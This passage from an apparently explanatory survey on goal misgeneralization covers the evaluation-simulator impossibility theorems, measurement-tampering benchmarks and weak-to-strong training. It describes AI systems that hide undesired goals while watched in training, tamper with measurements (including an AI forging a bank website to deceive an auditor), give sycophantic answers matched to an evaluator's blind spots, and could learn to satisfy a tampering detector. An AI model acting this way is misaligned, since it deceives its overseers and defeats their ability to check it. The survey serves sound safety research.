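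When the share of distinguishing levels is zero (complete correlation), prioritized replay can't find one because it only reuses levels it has sampled. ACCEL couldn't find one in the main experiments either, because its changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could, such as moving the cheese away from the corner. The adversary could then create the distinguishing levels the method needs, and ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even though the original levels were completely correlated.

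The method also needs a reward function that is correct in those levels, because the reward function labels the disambiguating examples that the adversary finds. This suits a simulator that can check automatically whether the agent reached the cheese. It helps little when the developer cannot reliably score an unfamiliar situation, which is where inverse reward design would have the agent act cautiously.

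The guarantee covers only the set of levels available to the adversary. An agent that could recognize training might pursue the intended goal there and another one afterward, and its measured regret would be low. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical advanced system that has an undesired goal but would behave in training just like a system with the intended one, because it knows that its developers will penalize it for showing its own goal. The ghost-seeking agent in the gradient routing experiment is a simple example of behavior that depends on oversight, although it learned this behavior because the reward favored it, not because it understood its developers.

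## When the unwanted rule is to say what the evaluator would approve

Active querying, minimax-regret training and choosing between learned rewards all need a person or program that can give the right answer to a disambiguating example. They fail when the spurious rule is to give whatever answer the evaluator will mark correct. That rule gives the same answers as honest reporting wherever the evaluator is right, so the only examples that separate the two are ones the evaluator gets wrong.

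*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most probable, so a model that overlooks a bug and calls the program correct is mistaken but honest. They call a model that gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct an *evaluation simulator*.

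### The engineer who misses subtle bugs

Friedl and colleagues use the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether programs are correct. Suppose every training label is right, but the model has become good enough to find subtle bugs that the engineer would miss.

| Program | In the training data? | Engineer's verdict | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
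| No bug | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug | yes | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Subtle bug | no | correct | incorrect | correct |

The two rules agree on every training example and differ only in the last row. If diversification had produced one head for each rule, active querying would send the engineer programs with subtle bugs, because the heads disagree on those. The engineer would mark every one "correct", so the developer would keep the evaluation simulator. Asking for 16 labels instead of one would only make the developer more confident in the wrong head, because the simulator's rule is to match this engineer's verdicts and none of them can count against it.

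A better evaluator helps. Astronomers first inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and they could check claims about the planet directly once Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A developer could likewise give the engineer more time or more thorough tests. But the improved evaluator will have its own blind spots, and a model can learn to match its judgments too. Friedl and colleagues think developers will probably never be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

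### The impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues describe training as a set $\mathcal{S}$ of situations and a reward $U$. For a situation $\sigma$, let $\Pi_U(\sigma)$ be the set of policies that earn the highest expected reward under $U$. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between $U$ and another reward $\tilde U$ if

$$\Pi_U(\sigma) = \Pi_{\tilde U}(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

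This is complete correlation applied to goals. The two rewards may be quite different functions, but in the training situations, an agent that is optimal for one is also optimal for the other.

Their Lemma 1 says that if the two rewards call for very different behavior in some new situation, and training may output any agent that performs optimally on $\mathcal{S}$, then it may output one whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof constructs such an agent:

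1. Take an agent that maximizes $\tilde U$ in every possible situation.
2. Because of the ambiguity, everything it does in training also maximizes $U$, so its training record is perfect.
3. In the new situation, it competently does something that is very bad according to $U$.
4. Training may output any agent with a perfect record, so it may output this one.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. Let $U$ reward the answer that is most probably true, and let $\tilde U$ reward the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same answers maximize both rewards. If it makes mistakes in other situations, the rewards diverge there. A training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, which maximizes $\tilde U$, even though all the feedback was correct.

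Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator that already makes mistakes in training, and its conclusion is stronger. If the agent can predict the mistakes, every agent that maximizes the training reward is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the model is 95% sure that a program contains a subtle bug, and the engineer misses 80% of such bugs but never rejects a sound program. The engineer will then mark the program "incorrect" with probability 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so answering "correct" earns the reward 81% of the time, while the honest answer, "incorrect", earns it only 19% of the time.

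Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer instead gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of programs, the honest answer would match the verdict with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and honesty would still get the highest expected reward. The harm depends on whether the model can tell when the evaluator will be wrong.

### The premise of indifference

Theorem 5.2 depends on the idea of an indifferent training strategy. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A procedure that stops only when the agent passes a performance test is not indifferent between an agent that passes and one that fails, but it may well be indifferent between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator, since both pass.

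This premise already contains much of the conclusion. If a strategy might output any agent with a perfect training record, and the proof establishes that a simulator can have one, then the strategy might output the simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that no strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. But an optimizer has an inductive bias even when the feedback is neutral, and the theorem does not rule out a bias that reliably favors honesty. The theorem does imply that developers would need some other reason to believe their optimizer has that bias, because a perfect training record is no evidence of it.

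It is hard to say whether the bias favors the honest rule or the simulator's. The honest rule might be simpler, because it doesn't require a model of the engineer's blind spots. But pretraining on human writing teaches a model to predict what people would say, so the simulator's rule may be just as easy to learn. Midtraining documents that describe an honest assistant could shift the prior toward honesty, but in the Coin and Charter experiment a small share of contrary examples undid most of the documents' effect. An evaluator's systematic mistakes would be contrary examples too, so a developer who relies on a prior for honesty also has to keep such mistakes out of the training data.

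Access to a model's internals could also separate the two rules, because a developer who could read the model's beliefs could reward honest answers directly. But those beliefs are hard to find. A model that predicts the engineer well may represent both "this program is correct" and "the engineer will think this program is correct", and a probe trained on programs that the engineer judged accurately could pick up either one.

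*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a way to bring out a model's knowledge without human labels, by having the model generate its own. Pretrained models are much better than people at one of the tasks, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Prompting the models with weak human labels did not bring out their full ability, so a model can have knowledge that its evaluators' labels don't reveal. But the method did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in pretraining connects the sun with the quality of a poem, so the model had no basis for finding that rule.

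Honesty is presumably more familiar to a language model than a taste for poems about the sun, but other familiar concepts compete with it. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), unsupervised elicitation methods mostly label examples by whichever feature is most salient to the model, whatever the prompt asks for. When asked which online comments were sexually explicit, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The researchers also added distracting features to mathematics problems. Distractions such as verb tense lowered most methods' accuracy by only a few points, but sycophancy lowered it more, which the researchers attribute to its greater salience. Sycophancy is the most important competitor here because it is close to the evaluation simulator's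 rule. Priors and internals can lead training to favor either the honest rule or the simulator.

### Detecting measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing this problem. In each, several measurements are supposed to show whether an outcome occurred, but an agent can sometimes make them all positive when the outcome did not occur. The intended rule is to say whether the outcome occurred, and the spurious rule is to say whether the measurements will all be positive.

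In the "Diamond in a Vault" dataset, each example is a short program that begins with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then carry out several actions. Finally, three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard. All three measurements are still positive, because the rock passes the hardness check and the protector has overwritten the other two checks so that they always pass.

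The *trusted* set has 5,000 programs built only from simple actions that never cause tampering, so the measurements always match the truth and the two rules always give the same answer. The *untrusted* set has 20,000 programs that also use more complicated actions. These programs have measurements too, but it is not known whether the measurements are correct.

| Untrusted programs | Share |
|---|---|
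| All measurements positive, diamond present ("real positives") | 40% |
| All measurements positive, diamond gone ("fake positives") | 10% |
| All measurements negative | 35% |
| Measurements disagree with one another | 15% |

A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The best method in most of these tests, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses the last row of the table. It assumes that an agent that sometimes tampers successfully will sometimes fail, and that a failed attempt leaves the measurements inconsistent:

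1. Train a model to predict the measurements on both sets, then freeze it.
2. Train a linear probe on its activations to separate untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted examples.
3. Apply the probe to untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, and flag those that look like the inconsistent ones.

Daniels and colleagues later ran ACE and DivDis on two of the datasets, the diamonds and a set of stories. In the stories, an AI system has to reach a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor instead, for example by forging the bank's website. ACE and DivDis both treated the untrusted set as unlabeled, ignoring its measurements. Probing for evidence of tampering did best, scoring 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 1% of it on the diamonds and did much better than two simple baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat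 the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

ACE did not need a person to choose between its heads. In these datasets, the measurements are almost always positive when the outcome is good, so nearly all their errors are bad outcomes that look good. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained the heads to disagree only by having the measurement head output "yes" and the other "no", and kept the second head as the detector. They used the known direction of the errors in place of a label that an evaluator could not have given. The same reasoning would apply to an engineer who misses bugs but never reports bugs that aren't there, so the developer should keep the head that predicts more bugs. It would not apply to an engineer who also rejects sound programs that look unfamiliar.

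The test also suited ACE because Daniels and colleagues set its lower bound on the mix rate to 0.1, close to the share of fake positives in the untrusted examples (about 10%). But ACE could still work if an agent never failed when it tampered, whereas the probe would have nothing to learn from because the untrusted set would contain no inconsistent measurements.

The dataset closest to the engineer example gave much worse results. Each input contains a problem description, a set of test cases and a function. A fake positive is a function that passes every test but is wrong. For example, a function meant to add two numbers could return double the first number and still pass if each test adds a number to itself. The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer. None of the methods Roger and colleagues tried, including probing for evidence of tampering, improved on the simplest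 baselines. Their model had 2 billion parameters and was poor at judging the functions even when trained on the true answers, so a more capable model might do better. ACE has no published result on this dataset.

In all four datasets, the researchers produced the tampering by writing the harmful actions or prompting a model for them. No agent had learned to tamper or had an incentive to avoid detection. If a developer rewarded an agent for passing the detector, the detector would become part of the evaluator, and the agent could learn to satisfy it just as it could learn to satisfy the original measurements.

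### When a stronger student learns from a weaker teacher

Theorem 5.1 predicts that a model will copy its evaluator's systematic mistakes if it maximizes the training reward. Real models often copy only some of them. In *weak-to-strong training*, a small model (the teacher) labels examples, and a more capable pretrained model (the student) trains on those labels. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this setup in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. They found that students often became more accurate than their teachers but still copied some of the teachers' errors.

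Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the teacher has learned a shortcut. Call an example *mismatched* if the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a cow on sand. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of mismatched examples in the teacher's labeled data, $\eta_u$ the share in the student's unlabeled data, and $\eta_t$ the share in use. They analyze a regression task in which teacher and student start with different pretrained features. If the two represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited unlabeled data, the errors are proportional to

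$$\text{teacher: } p + B(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + B(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation of the background. $B$ measures how strongly that representation separates mismatched examples from ordinary ones. The table gives the errors when $p$ is 2, $B$ is 20, and half the examples in use are mismatched.

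| Mismatched share, teacher's data | Mismatched share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.00 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The student does best when its data have the same mix as the teacher's. It cannot reproduce how the teacher's errors vary with the background, so it learns their average over the unlabeled data. That average is smallest when the mix matches the one the teacher trained on. In the third row, the student ends up worse than its teacher, and more unlabeled data would not help.

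The second row is surprising because balanced unlabeled data should help a learner separate animals from landscapes. Diversification methods depend on mismatched target inputs for this purpose, but they leave those inputs unlabeled. In weak-to-strong training, the teacher labels them, often by following its shortcut, so adding them passes more of the shortcut on to the student.

Experiments with image classifiers mostly agreed with the theory. Liu and colleagues trained teachers on the original, imbalanced versions of four datasets, including Waterbirds. Students beat their teachers on average in all four when the unlabeled data had the same imbalance, and the gain shrank as the researchers balanced that data. In one of the four, the background always matched the label. A student can therefore improve on its teacher even under complete correlation, but the improvement does not mean that the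 student learned the intended rule.

To remedy mismatched shares, they also propose training the student a second time on only the examples about which it is most confident, with a loss that limits the penalty for disagreeing with any one of the teacher's labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training. When the teacher's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, where the teacher's labels were nearly always right. Keeping only those examples removed most of the mislabeled ones, but also most of those on which the two rules disagree. Nearly all the remaining examples fit both rules, so any preference for the intended rule had to come from the student's pretrained features.

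The theory also assumes that the teacher would learn the intended rule exactly with enough data. The teacher's errors come from too few examples, but the engineer's blind spot would remain no matter how many programs the engineer reviewed.

### Telling the model who is judging

A developer who knows how an evaluator goes wrong can include that information in the training data. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, then describe an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. This method tries to teach the model how its answers should change as the evaluator improves, whereas inoculation prompting tries to separate the flawed feedback from the model's normal behavior.

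They tested it on one-digit additions, where Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned $s$, the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, the prompt stated $s$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. At test time, the prompt told the model that the evaluator's suggestibility was 0, a value it had never seen in training.

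| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled among examples | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine six runs in which the method worked well with three in which the model stayed as sycophantic as it had been before training. The training data were also not fully ambiguous. Whenever $s$ was below 1, correcting the user brought a higher reward than agreeing, so the model saw cases that favored honesty and had to extend that pattern to a stricter evaluator.

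In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. A language model rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without the labels. The model scored 82.0% before fine-tuning, so the labels prevented only part of the drop caused by the slanted data.

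Both experiments depend on descriptions that match the evaluator's actual flaws. The researchers set the suggestibility and chose the slants, so they could describe them accurately. A developer who doesn't know which bugs the engineer misses can't write such a description. They can only ask for an ideal evaluator and hope the model's idea of one goes beyond the engineer's.
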